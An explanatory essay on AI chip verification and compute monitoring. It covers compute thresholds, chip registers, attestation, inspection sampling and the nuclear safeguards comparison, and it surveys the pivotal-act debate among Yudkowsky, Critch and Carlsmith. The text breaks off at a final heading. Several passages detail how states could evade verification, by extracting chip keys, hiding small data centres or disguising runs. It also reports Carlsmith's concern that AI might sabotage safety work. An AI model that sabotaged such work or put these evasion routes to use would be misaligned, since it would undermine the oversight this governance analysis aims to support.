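# Does compute monitoring and chip verification need advanced AI to build?

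## What do compute monitoring and chip verification have to do?

Compute monitoring and chip verification are ways to check how much calculation goes into artificial intelligence, on whose machines, and within what limits. "Compute" means the amount of calculation available or used. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Most AI compute comes from AI chips, which are processors that firms such as Nvidia design for training and running AI models. Analysts often express a mixed stock of chips as a number of "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2022. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, and researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further and ban the largest training runs. Such limits are of little use unless somebody can check whether others comply. Some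 people want AI systems to build the tools for this, while others think ordinary engineers can build them once governments want it done.

### Why chips

A model acquires its abilities in training, when computers adjust billions of internal numbers to fit large amounts of data. The strongest models have needed the most compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects statistics on AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable of their day) has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it had on record in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Few organisations can buy enough chips for training at this level. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers who do so typically use more than 100,000 H100s.

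*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the standard case for controlling AI through chips, based on four properties. Large AI data centres draw tens of megawatts and can cover several football fields, so outsiders can find them. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it by disconnecting it from the network. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Very few firms can make them. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, because anyone who obtains a copy can make another, which is why the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. The paper compares compute with uranium because of this difference.

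The comparison is loose because training compute only roughly predicts what a model can do, and the compute needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. Still, a rule about AI chips can work while affecting very few people, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to a figure O'Gara and colleagues cite.

AI chips depend on a few suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), an AI chip has a logic die that does the calculating, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply it with data, and advanced packaging that joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the logic dies and does the packaging. It has about 90% of the world's advanced-node fabrication, meaning production with the finest circuit patterns. Three firms supply nearly all the memory.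 According to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), SK Hynix took 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon.

AI chip production is better tracked through high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging than through advanced logic. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of both memory and packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The rest of the logic goes into phones, PCs and similar products. Monitoring shipments of high-bandwidth memory would therefore capture AI chip production and little else.

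China is developing its own high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines. Reuters' sources said in October that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would begin limited production of high-bandwidth memory within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, against around 70% at SK Hynix. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei already ships its own high-bandwidth memory without naming the source. EUV lithography is further from commercial production. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts a Shanghai start-up's prototype light source three to five years from mass production. The light source is only one part of the machine, and *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses the late 2030s as its anchor date for complete Chinese machines at commercial scale.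 So the supply chain will probably stay narrow for years, but monitoring it will need consent from China as well as from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States.

### One rule, three jobs

Suppose a rule banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit like this is called a compute threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above the same number, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper and a training run gets a third of that in practice, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 83 million chip-hours. A cheat could spread those over many chips for a few days or fewer chips for many months. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, so nine months is a fair guess at how long a patient cheat would take.

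| Limit on one run | H100s needed over nine months | Time on a site with 700,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 130 | about 70 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,300 | about 12 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 13,000 | about 5 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 130,000 | about 50 days |

The capacity in the last column is realistic. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has roughly that much. The rows are realistic too, since *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found strict limits in four published proposals, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Each tenfold cut in the limit means a verifier can leave only a tenth as many chips unaccounted for.

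Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory say that a verifier policing such a limit has to track newly made chips, find the chips that already exist, and check what the known chips are doing.

The verifier uses a register to track each new chip from the factory through testing, packaging and shipping to a data centre. The hypothetical rule tolerates very little leakage, since 13,000 chips are about one in 1,500 of the roughly 20.2 million now in existence. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect this job to be manageable today, because so few plants are involved that governments could halt production as a last resort. They are judging only technical feasibility and set aside sovereignty problems, such as a government refusing to let inspectors into a factory.

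Existing chips are harder to track than new ones. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them, but it has matched only 15% to particular buildings, because it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would trace many of the rest and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were H100s, they would be enough for dozens of forbidden runs at once. Search methods range from satellite images to whistleblowers, and all of them work less well on smaller sites. Once the tracking of new chips works, however, the hidden stock stops growing, so the search has an end.

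Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking individual chips, though looking only for data centres might seem simpler. Developers are getting better at distributed training, which splits one run among many sites, so a developer who breaks an agreement may never need a conspicuous building. There are also far fewer chip factories than places to put a server.

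Knowing where a chip is isn't enough to know what it is doing. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month in late 2025. Each run, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be legal under the imaginary rule. Using the same chips for a month to train one model would exceed the rule's limit more than fourfold, yet the two months would look alike from the road. Much of the work in any data centre is also inference, which means running finished models for users, and the rule does not cover it.

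Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests whether the register is true, and the owner then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain to hide a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s produces about 876 million chip-hours a year, so the owner must account for more than 90% of them before a verifier can exclude a run of 83 million chip-hours. With 700,000 chips, the owner must account for more than 98%. A careful verifier would ask for more, since a cheater may run its chips more efficiently than the one-third assumed here, or pool unexplained hours from several sites.

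### Verification and enforcement

All three jobs belong to verification, which gives one party grounds for confidence that another is keeping the rule, usually by detecting breaches. Enforcement is whatever stops or punishes a breach, such as sanctions, an end to chip deliveries or cutting the power to a site. Under the imaginary rule, verification is over once the verifier has good reason to say that somebody trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten also stop at detection and leave the response open. A treaty could fail at the response stage even if every verification instrument worked. Verification doesn't have to detect the breach directly, though. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty can treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation, as nuclear agreements do.

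Some tools both identify who has not complied and enforce the rules. For example, engineers could design a chip that runs only with a valid licence, which the licensing authority renews or withholds. Withholding the licence shows who has not complied and switches the chip off. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any decision to withhold a licence, because a government that could do so alone would have power over other people's computers.

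### Hashes, keys and firmware

Many of the proposed tools rely on a few ideas from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the string or find a second file that produces the same string. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a model today while keeping the model secret. An inspector who sees the model next year can recompute the hash to check whether anyone has altered the model.

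A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody without the private key can forge it. A manufacturer can place a private key inside a chip at the factory. To check on that chip later, a verifier sends it a new random number, which the chip signs and returns. Because the number is new, a recording of an old reply won't work, so the reply must come from that chip or from someone who has its key. The verifier can also use the reply time to calculate the maximum distance to the chip.

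Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its functions. Under secure boot, a chip refuses to start firmware that lacks its maker's signature. In attestation, the chip computes a hash of the firmware it has loaded and signs the result, so a remote verifier can tell which version is running. Attestation is useful because a rule written into firmware binds only chips that run that firmware. It depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that an attacker who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. This risk explains the interest in physical protection, which includes tamper evidence, meaning that interference leaves a trace, and tamper resistance, which prevents interference.

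### Who is trying to cheat

How good these tools have to be depends on the opponent. The easiest opponent is a smuggler, who buys chips through front companies and moves them to a country that isn't allowed to have them. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that this already happens on a large scale. Smugglers mainly try to evade the first job, tracking new chips. Their customers want chips that work normally, and few smugglers have a laboratory that could extract a key from a chip. A signed reply showing that a chip is in the wrong country would expose many of them, even if the key's protection were mediocre.

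By contrast, a company that breaks the rule at home has an address and a payroll, its chips are mostly known, and courts can compel it to open its books. Its best chance of cheating is in the third job, where it could register one large run as forty small experiments or as inference. Cheating on that scale would require many employees to keep quiet, and any of them might talk. The checks must also work without exposing trade secrets, since an honest company will not want inspectors to take its models.

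A well-resourced state can undermine all three jobs at once. It can build underground, close its airspace, control the electricity records and silence whistleblowers. It can have specialists extract a chip's key, spread a run over many small sites, and in time make its own chips. It also has reason to distrust the verifier's equipment, which could contain a back door for spies. Scher and Thiergart take this opponent as their standard case, and imagine the United States and China each checking on the other. Baker and colleagues judge that such a state could probably evade the technical checks, whether built into chips or attached to them, until research has made substantial progress. A hidden site could also be large enough to break the imaginary rule. The forbidden run needs about 13,000 H100-equivalents, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to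 100,000.

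## Why would anyone want an AI to build them?

The idea that AI should build these tools comes from a debate among AI safety researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Many fear that a badly designed AGI could kill everyone. If a careful group builds a safe one first, careless groups may still follow a year or two later, so the debate is about how the careful group should use its head start.

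### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the first group with an AGI that could destroy the world must use it for a "pivotal act", one large intervention that stops everyone else from building an AGI that does so. He wrote that five other actors will be able to destroy the world with AGI two years after the first can. His example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs with swarms of microscopic machines. He doesn't advocate this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need, because he thinks every act that would work is currently politically unacceptable.

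"Pivotal act" has a stricter meaning than its popular use suggests. The forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes the original definition, which requires that the act still make a large positive difference a billion years later. A better register of AI chips would hardly qualify by itself.

Yudkowsky's most relevant claim for chip verification is that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning something an AI too weak to be dangerous could do that would stop any other AI from destroying the world a year later. He reasons that if human ability were enough, people could do it today, but they can't because rival developers want to carry on and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. The AI would therefore have to work out something people could not, and he thinks an AI that can do so is dangerous. He also thinks it wouldn't help to have people check the AI's plan first,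 because they could only foresee all its effects if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field.

This argument is hard to rebut for any plan that must defeat unwilling opponents. It is less convincing for engineering, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a computer can take seconds to check a proof that took years to find. Unlike burning GPUs, verifying a treaty also doesn't require overpowering the parties, because they have agreed to it.

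Yudkowsky also allows an exception to his time limit. He writes that if all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay disaster, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. Limits on AI chips cover only hardware, so regulators would have to keep lowering a compute threshold as algorithms improved.

### Who should hold the tools

A few weeks before *AGI Ruin* appeared, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argued against AI companies planning such acts in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that an unsafe project will probably arise if the world lets every AGI project continue, but he doesn't think the first company to succeed should destroy its rivals' hardware. A company with that plan would frighten its competitors into racing harder, and it would have to hire people willing to attack other companies'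 property. Critch points out that a company will probably build AI with surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these abilities to influential people outside the company who had doubted they were possible, and those people can then help bring in regulation.

Critch does want humanity to have tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, such as devices that fire an electromagnetic pulse, but he wants somebody other than the AGI developers to build them. A commenter under the essay replied that people who plan pivotal acts have already given up on persuading outsiders, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another commenter said that a group with more technical ability needs less political power, and vice versa. Either would be enough if it were unlimited, but any realistic strategy needs some of both.

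In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, Critch accepts that no weak act exists but questions why one actor should do everything. Several states and companies could each contribute part of the change, and he calls this a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. One organisation might design the emitters and others install them in different countries. Critch admits that this takes more coordination and doesn't predict that it would succeed, but he thinks it would be safer because the world would change piece by piece.

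Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the example sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such schemes are.

Critch's division of labour fits controls inside chips, though he wasn't writing about them, since chip makers, governments and inspectors would each do part of the work. Some of Yudkowsky's questions are also easier to answer for chip verification. Verifiers would watch only AI chips, which is far less intrusive than watching every computer, and a treaty would set out who does the watching. His objection about countries that refuse to join still holds, because verification offers no protection against them.

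### AI labour for restraint

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that capabilities could improve faster and faster as AI systems take over more of AI research. If safety work still depends on human labour while capabilities research does not, he expects people to lose control of the systems they build, unless they can hold development back for a long time. He therefore wants AI labour to go into safety too, including what he calls capability restraint, the ability to hold back dangerous development.

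Carlsmith lists on-chip monitoring among the things AI might help develop for this purpose, along with trustworthy inspection that protects private information and cyberattack methods for shutting down dangerous projects. He also suggests that AI could design ways to make promises between rivals easier to verify. These are single items in a long list, and he doesn't develop any of them. His main case is for using AI to automate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. His essay therefore only weakly supports the idea that AI should build chip verification, though it gives a general reason to try.

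Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether a useful AI must be dangerous. He describes a possible "sweet spot" where AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. He is unsure that it exists. AI might become useful and dangerous at the same time, or developers might pass through the sweet spot too quickly for it to matter. He also worries that AI systems may sabotage safety work specifically, or that people may be unable to tell good work from bad. But he thinks the sweet spot may come at different levels of capability for different jobs, and that helping rivals coordinate may take less capability than alignment research. If so, AI could become useful for verification fairly early.

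Carlsmith also doubts that safety has to come from one decisive act. It could instead come from small improvements by many people and AI systems, which he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Chip verification is much closer to this than to burning GPUs.

### The proposal in four premises

None of these authors makes a full case for having AI build chip verification. Assembled from their arguments, it would go like this:

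1. Limits on AI need verification.
2. People cannot build the verification tools in time.
3. An AI too weak to be dangerous can build them.
4. States will use the tools once they exist.

Limits on AI need verification, and demand for enforceable limits is growing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that recommends joint work on verification technology. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

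A government can enforce rules on its own companies through its courts, so the case for verification is strongest for agreements between rival states. The test is whether rivals have kept burdensome promises that nobody could check. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and secretly kept making biological weapons. An unverified AI treaty might do better if every party feared the technology more than it feared falling behind.

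**People cannot build the tools in time.** Whether this is true depends on when the tools could be ready and when whatever the limits are supposed to prevent would happen. The employees' letter suggested the second date was close, because it said the companies were near to fully automating AI research. The first date is harder to estimate. A tool may not exist yet only because nobody has paid for it. A better test would be to fund a capable team for a year or two, let hostile experts attack its prototypes, and see which ones survive. If the team succeeds with a tool before the second date, the claim is false for that tool.

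**An AI too weak to be dangerous can build them.** Yudkowsky objects partly because abilities spread. He wrote that an AI that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. A pseudonymous writer, lc (2026), replied in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* that this had turned out wrong in the way that matters, because AI companies spend billions on training for particular fields and the models improve much faster in those fields than elsewhere. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered in the comments that specialised training can take a model only slightly past the frontier in one field, and that going much further means making the model better at everything. He added that developers get good results most easily where solutions are easy to check.

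Both points apply to chip security. An engineer can quickly test whether firmware refuses unsigned code, but testing whether a chip will withstand five years of attacks by a state laboratory takes much longer. The experiment to test this premise would give one AI system a precisely described tool to build, pay experts to attack the result, and then test the same system for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Security is a difficult field for this experiment because the skills needed to protect a chip overlap with those needed to break into one.

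Critch's process depends on states using the tools once they exist, and Yudkowsky's questions about countries that refuse cast doubt on that. The best evidence is how governments treat cheap checks they could already require. A government that ignores those probably won't adopt expensive ones just because an AI designed them.

Anyone who believes both that states would use the tools and that people can't build them in time has to explain why governments willing to let foreign inspectors into their data centres wouldn't pay engineers to develop the equipment now. One possible answer is that states won't commit to a treaty until they have seen that somebody can check compliance, so a working prototype could create the missing political will. That is plausible for prototypes, which need few people and little money, but less so for fitting equipment to millions of chips, which needs government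 backing whoever designs the equipment.

### Four meanings of "needs AI"

People who say that verification "needs AI" can mean four different things. In a hypothetical case where a limit must take effect in two years, the meanings differ in how long a tool would take to build with and without AI.

| Meaning | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible without AI | never | 1 year |
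| Too late without AI | 3 years | 1 year |
| Faster with AI | 18 months | 6 months |
| No help from AI | 1 year | 1 year |

Yudkowsky's pivotal act belongs in the top row because he thinks the AI must find something that people could not. The case for AI-built verification usually requires only that the tools would come "too late without AI", and whether they would depends on the deadline. If the limit could wait four years, people alone would finish the three-year tool in time, and AI would only speed up the work.

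"No help from AI" covers work that better design doesn't shorten, such as negotiating access to a military site. This work may still be hard or slow. A tool that would take five years with or without AI belongs in this category, even though it would miss the two-year deadline. One tool can fall under several meanings, because AI might write its software in a week but not speed up its installation. Only the top two rows describe a need in the ordinary sense.

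### Two meanings of "advanced AI"

In 2022, AI that could do serious engineering by itself was almost entirely hypothetical. As of December 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

They have also become much better at AI research. PostTrainBench, a test introduced in March 2026, gives an agent a model that anyone can download and measures how well the agent improves it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports scores of 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, 23.2% for the leader in March and 44.7% for Locus in August. Locus is an agent system from the company Intology. It ran on Claude Opus 5, which scored 34.1% without a special software framework, so better software can get considerably more out of an existing model. The scores also give some support to Carlsmith's worry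 that AI may learn to speed up AI research before it learns to do the safety work that should keep pace.

"Advanced AI" can mean **available AI**, the systems that exist in December 2026, or **stronger AI**, which nobody has built yet. Stronger AI could be anything from a slightly better programming agent to the AGI that Yudkowsky had in mind. If a tool would come too late without available AI, a government could hire engineers, give them AI agents and start at once. Using widely available agents to write chip firmware would add little to the danger they already pose, though a rival state might not trust the result. If a tool needs stronger AI, developers would have to keep advancing AI to build the tool meant to limit it.

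## How much can be done with inspectors, records and cameras?

Some verification is possible with existing tools. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. If a chip's location can't yet be verified remotely, an inspector can go and look at it. Writing in 2024, they thought governments could start a regime of declarations and inspections straight away, while remote location checks that could withstand a state's attempts to defeat them were at least two years off. They assume far more political will than exists today, similar to the American response to the September 11 attacks but shared by all the major powers.

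Under this regime, each government declares the data centres that hold AI chips and the number and type of chips in each, and the verifier enters them in a register. Inspectors visit the sites and check a random sample of chips against the register. Between visits, cameras watch the racks and the exits, and seals on the server cabinets show whether anyone has opened them. When a chip breaks or changes hands, the owner updates the register. Scher and Thiergart also suggest moving AI chips into a small number of buildings, so that inspectors would have fewer sites to monitor. Companies would still own and use the chips.

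New chips enter the register at the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and inspectors could compare each plant's production records with the deliveries that data centres report. Some of the chips on every silicon wafer don't work, so a plant could report good chips as faulty and sell them secretly. If the plants made ten million AI chips a year, falsely scrapping 0.13% of them would supply the 13,000 needed for a nine-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the plant destroy its rejects as well as check its records. They could also compare reported chip output with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, because every chip of a given model uses the same number of memory stacks.

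### Counting by sample

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a fraction *f* of the chips on the register is missing, each random check has a chance *f* of finding a gap, so the chance of finding at least one gap in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks give about a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of finding a gap takes 3/*f* checks.

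The chance that a given number of checks will detect missing chips depends only on the share that is missing, so 300 checks work as well on a site with two million chips as on one with 20,000 if the same share is gone. But a compute threshold fixes the number of chips a cheat needs, and that number is a smaller share of a bigger site. The table applies the formula to a site with 700,000 H100s from which a cheat has removed enough chips for a nine-month run.

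| Limit on one run | H100s removed | Share of the site | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 130 | 0.019% | about 16,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,300 | 0.19% | about 1,600 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 13,000 | 1.9% | about 160 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 130,000 | 19% | about 15 |

If a check takes ten minutes, one inspector can do 160 in three or four working days. The checks for the strictest limit would take one person more than a year, or a team of 20 about three and a half weeks.

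A determined state would try to make the assumptions behind this arithmetic false. If it knows which site comes next, it can move chips there overnight, so the inspectors must come at short notice and either have cameras at the exits or visit several sites at once. They must choose which chips to check, read each one's serial number and see it running, since an empty casing could look like a chip at a glance. If repairs and clerical errors leave 0.5% of the entries wrong at any time, 300 checks will also turn up one or two discrepancies on average at a site where nobody is cheating, and the inspectors will have to trace each one through the repair records.

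The larger problem is that the sample comes from the register, so no number of checks will reveal a chip that a government never declared.

### Checking what the chips do

A chip can sit in its rack behind an unbroken seal and still take part in a forbidden training run. Restricting the cabling is one low-tech remedy. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas chips that answer users' questions in text send out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a link to the outside that can carry text but not training data. Inspectors would have to check the cables and keep monitoring them, but they wouldn't need to see any code. At the speeds assumed for the table, 128 H100s do about 10²⁴ FLOP in nine months, so a group working alone would barely reach the strictest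 limit. The method gets weaker as developers learn to train over slow connections, and it would also hinder large training runs that the treaty allows.

Staff may know things that the cables don't reveal. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as nearly ready to use, since they need no new technology, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. By the sampling formula, if 100 people know about a secret run and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, again about 95%. If the state picks staff for loyalty and frightens them, so that each has only a 0.3% chance, the overall chance falls to 26%. Inspectors can also interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts, but this stops working once staff learn to lie well.

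When nothing else gives assurance, the operator can switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback that makes the whole regime sufficient for known chips. Inspectors then only have to confirm that the machines stay off, which they can do with a power meter and a camera, without seeing any code. But a shutdown is very expensive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of computing equipment in an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of power, so shutting down New Carlisle, which has about one gigawatt, would idle nearly $40 billion of investment.

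### What access costs

Even an inspector who only counts chips learns how much compute a country has and where it is, which would interest military planners. An inspector who checks the work on the chips may see code, data or the model itself. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. Under those assumptions, they judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort, using special equipment that checks computations without revealing them.

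Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic and think states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice. The disagreement is mostly about politics. Scher and Thiergart imagine governments frightened enough to let foreign inspectors in, while Harack and colleagues imagine governments that still guard their secrets. Both could be right about their own case. If so, how much new technology verification needs, and whether AI is needed to build it, depends on how much access governments refuse.

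Inspections would also intrude on sovereignty. Foreign officials would choose, on the day, which building to enter, and might ask a government to turn off its own companies' machines. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspecting a server room doesn't mean walking through a military base.

The burden would also fall unevenly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, while all Chinese companies combined own just over 5%. This concentration makes declarations easier, because the US government could get most of them from five firms under its own law. But if each side had to open everything it owned, the Americans would expose more than ten times as much compute as the Chinese.

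### Looking for undeclared chips

For undeclared chips, the verifier has to start from outside estimates such as Epoch AI's. Epoch puts the world total at 20.2 million chips, with 15.7 million traced to an owner and 15% traced to a building, but all three figures need some correction.

The 20.2 million figure measures computing power in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. It runs only to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at that point, because chips take time to install. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had put deliveries at roughly 15 million a year earlier, so the total is now probably near 40 million.

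Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* traces chips to owners through company disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports. Nobody has tracked the individual chips. For Google's own chips alone, Epoch AI gives a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the gap between those figures is about a hundred times the 13,000 chips a cheat needs for 10²⁶ FLOP. A verifier could use such estimates to decide which companies to question, but not to detect whether 13,000 chips have gone missing. Another 4.5 million have no named owner, including about 1.1 million that Epoch AI assigns to China as a whole. The Chinese total excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites one estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 in 2024.

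The 15% figure, which described 13 large American sites in November 2025, is out of date. Epoch AI now estimates that it has located 46% of the world's AI compute as of 3 December 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. It used news reports, building permits and commercial satellite images, and had no power to make anybody answer questions. The compute it hasn't located has still probably grown, from about 12.5 million H100-equivalents to about 21 million, because companies are installing chips faster than Epoch AI is finding them. Most of that compute is unlikely to be hidden, because the researchers mainly look for sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

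A site with 13,000 H100s needs about 13 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts. Data centres of that size use cooling towers, and a row of them beside a building of 2,000 square metres looks unusual from above. A site a tenth as large is harder to identify because it uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

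The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin, because it comes from a single automated classifier, which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested in 2025. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Since none were between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real limit could be lower. It could also be higher for some designs. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling equipment on the outside, according to Epoch AI, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips, which probably takes well over 10 megawatts. Epoch AI's researchers recognised a group of Amazon buildings in Mississippi because it resembled one they already knew in Indiana. If a state were hiding a data centre, they wouldn't have a known example to compare it with. However, chips are getting hotter, and Epoch AI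 expects buildings without visible cooling to become less practical.

Large sites that nobody is trying to hide are visible even in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts for computing and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records could help with smaller sites, but only if the local utility cooperates. Even then, a steady load of 10 megawatts could equally come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites.

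Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verification regime could rely on searching for secret data centres. But both teams expect whistleblowers to help.

### What nuclear inspectors manage

For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run a system of inspections and records, called safeguards, to check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 places. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry publication. That is fewer than 40 people in the field on an average day, or about 11 inspector days a year for each place.

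An AI inspectorate of that size could cover the large sites. In a 2023 report that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds have more than 10 megawatts of power capacity. At 11 days each, inspecting even 1,325 of them would take about as many days as the IAEA spends now. But Pilz and Heim also estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres have more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspecting all of those at the same rate would take roughly 8 to 23 times as many days. Few of them hold AI chips, but somebody would have to find out which ones do.

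For the biggest sites, 11 days a year would be far too few. The IAEA works to deadlines for detecting missing nuclear material, known as timeliness goals in its reports on Iran (IAEA, 2026). These depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon, and the shortest is one month. A site with 700,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days, so monthly visits would come too late. Inspectors there would need to live nearby or have cameras and power meters that run all the time.

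Nuclear inspectors have been better at tracking declared material than at finding undeclared material. The IAEA has concluded that Iran kept nuclear material and activities at three places it hadn't declared, and the agency cannot say whether the material is still outside safeguards. Hidden chips should be even harder to detect, because uranium leaves traces in a room long after somebody has removed it and a server does not. However, hidden chips go out of date within years, while plutonium stays usable for millennia.

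Access also limits what the agency can conclude. It drew safeguards conclusions for 189 states for 2023, but for 175 for 2024 (IAEA, 2025). According to another IAEA document, it can no longer reach a conclusion about states whose older agreements restrict its inspections. Inspectors can also lose access suddenly, as they did in Iran when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 (IAEA, 2026). By that November, Iran had let inspectors back into almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, but it still hadn't sent the report it owed on the damaged sites and the material in them (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors had regularly visited some of the bombed sites, so a government deciding whether to declare its data centres might well worry that it is giving its rivals a list of targets.

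### Where ordinary AI would help

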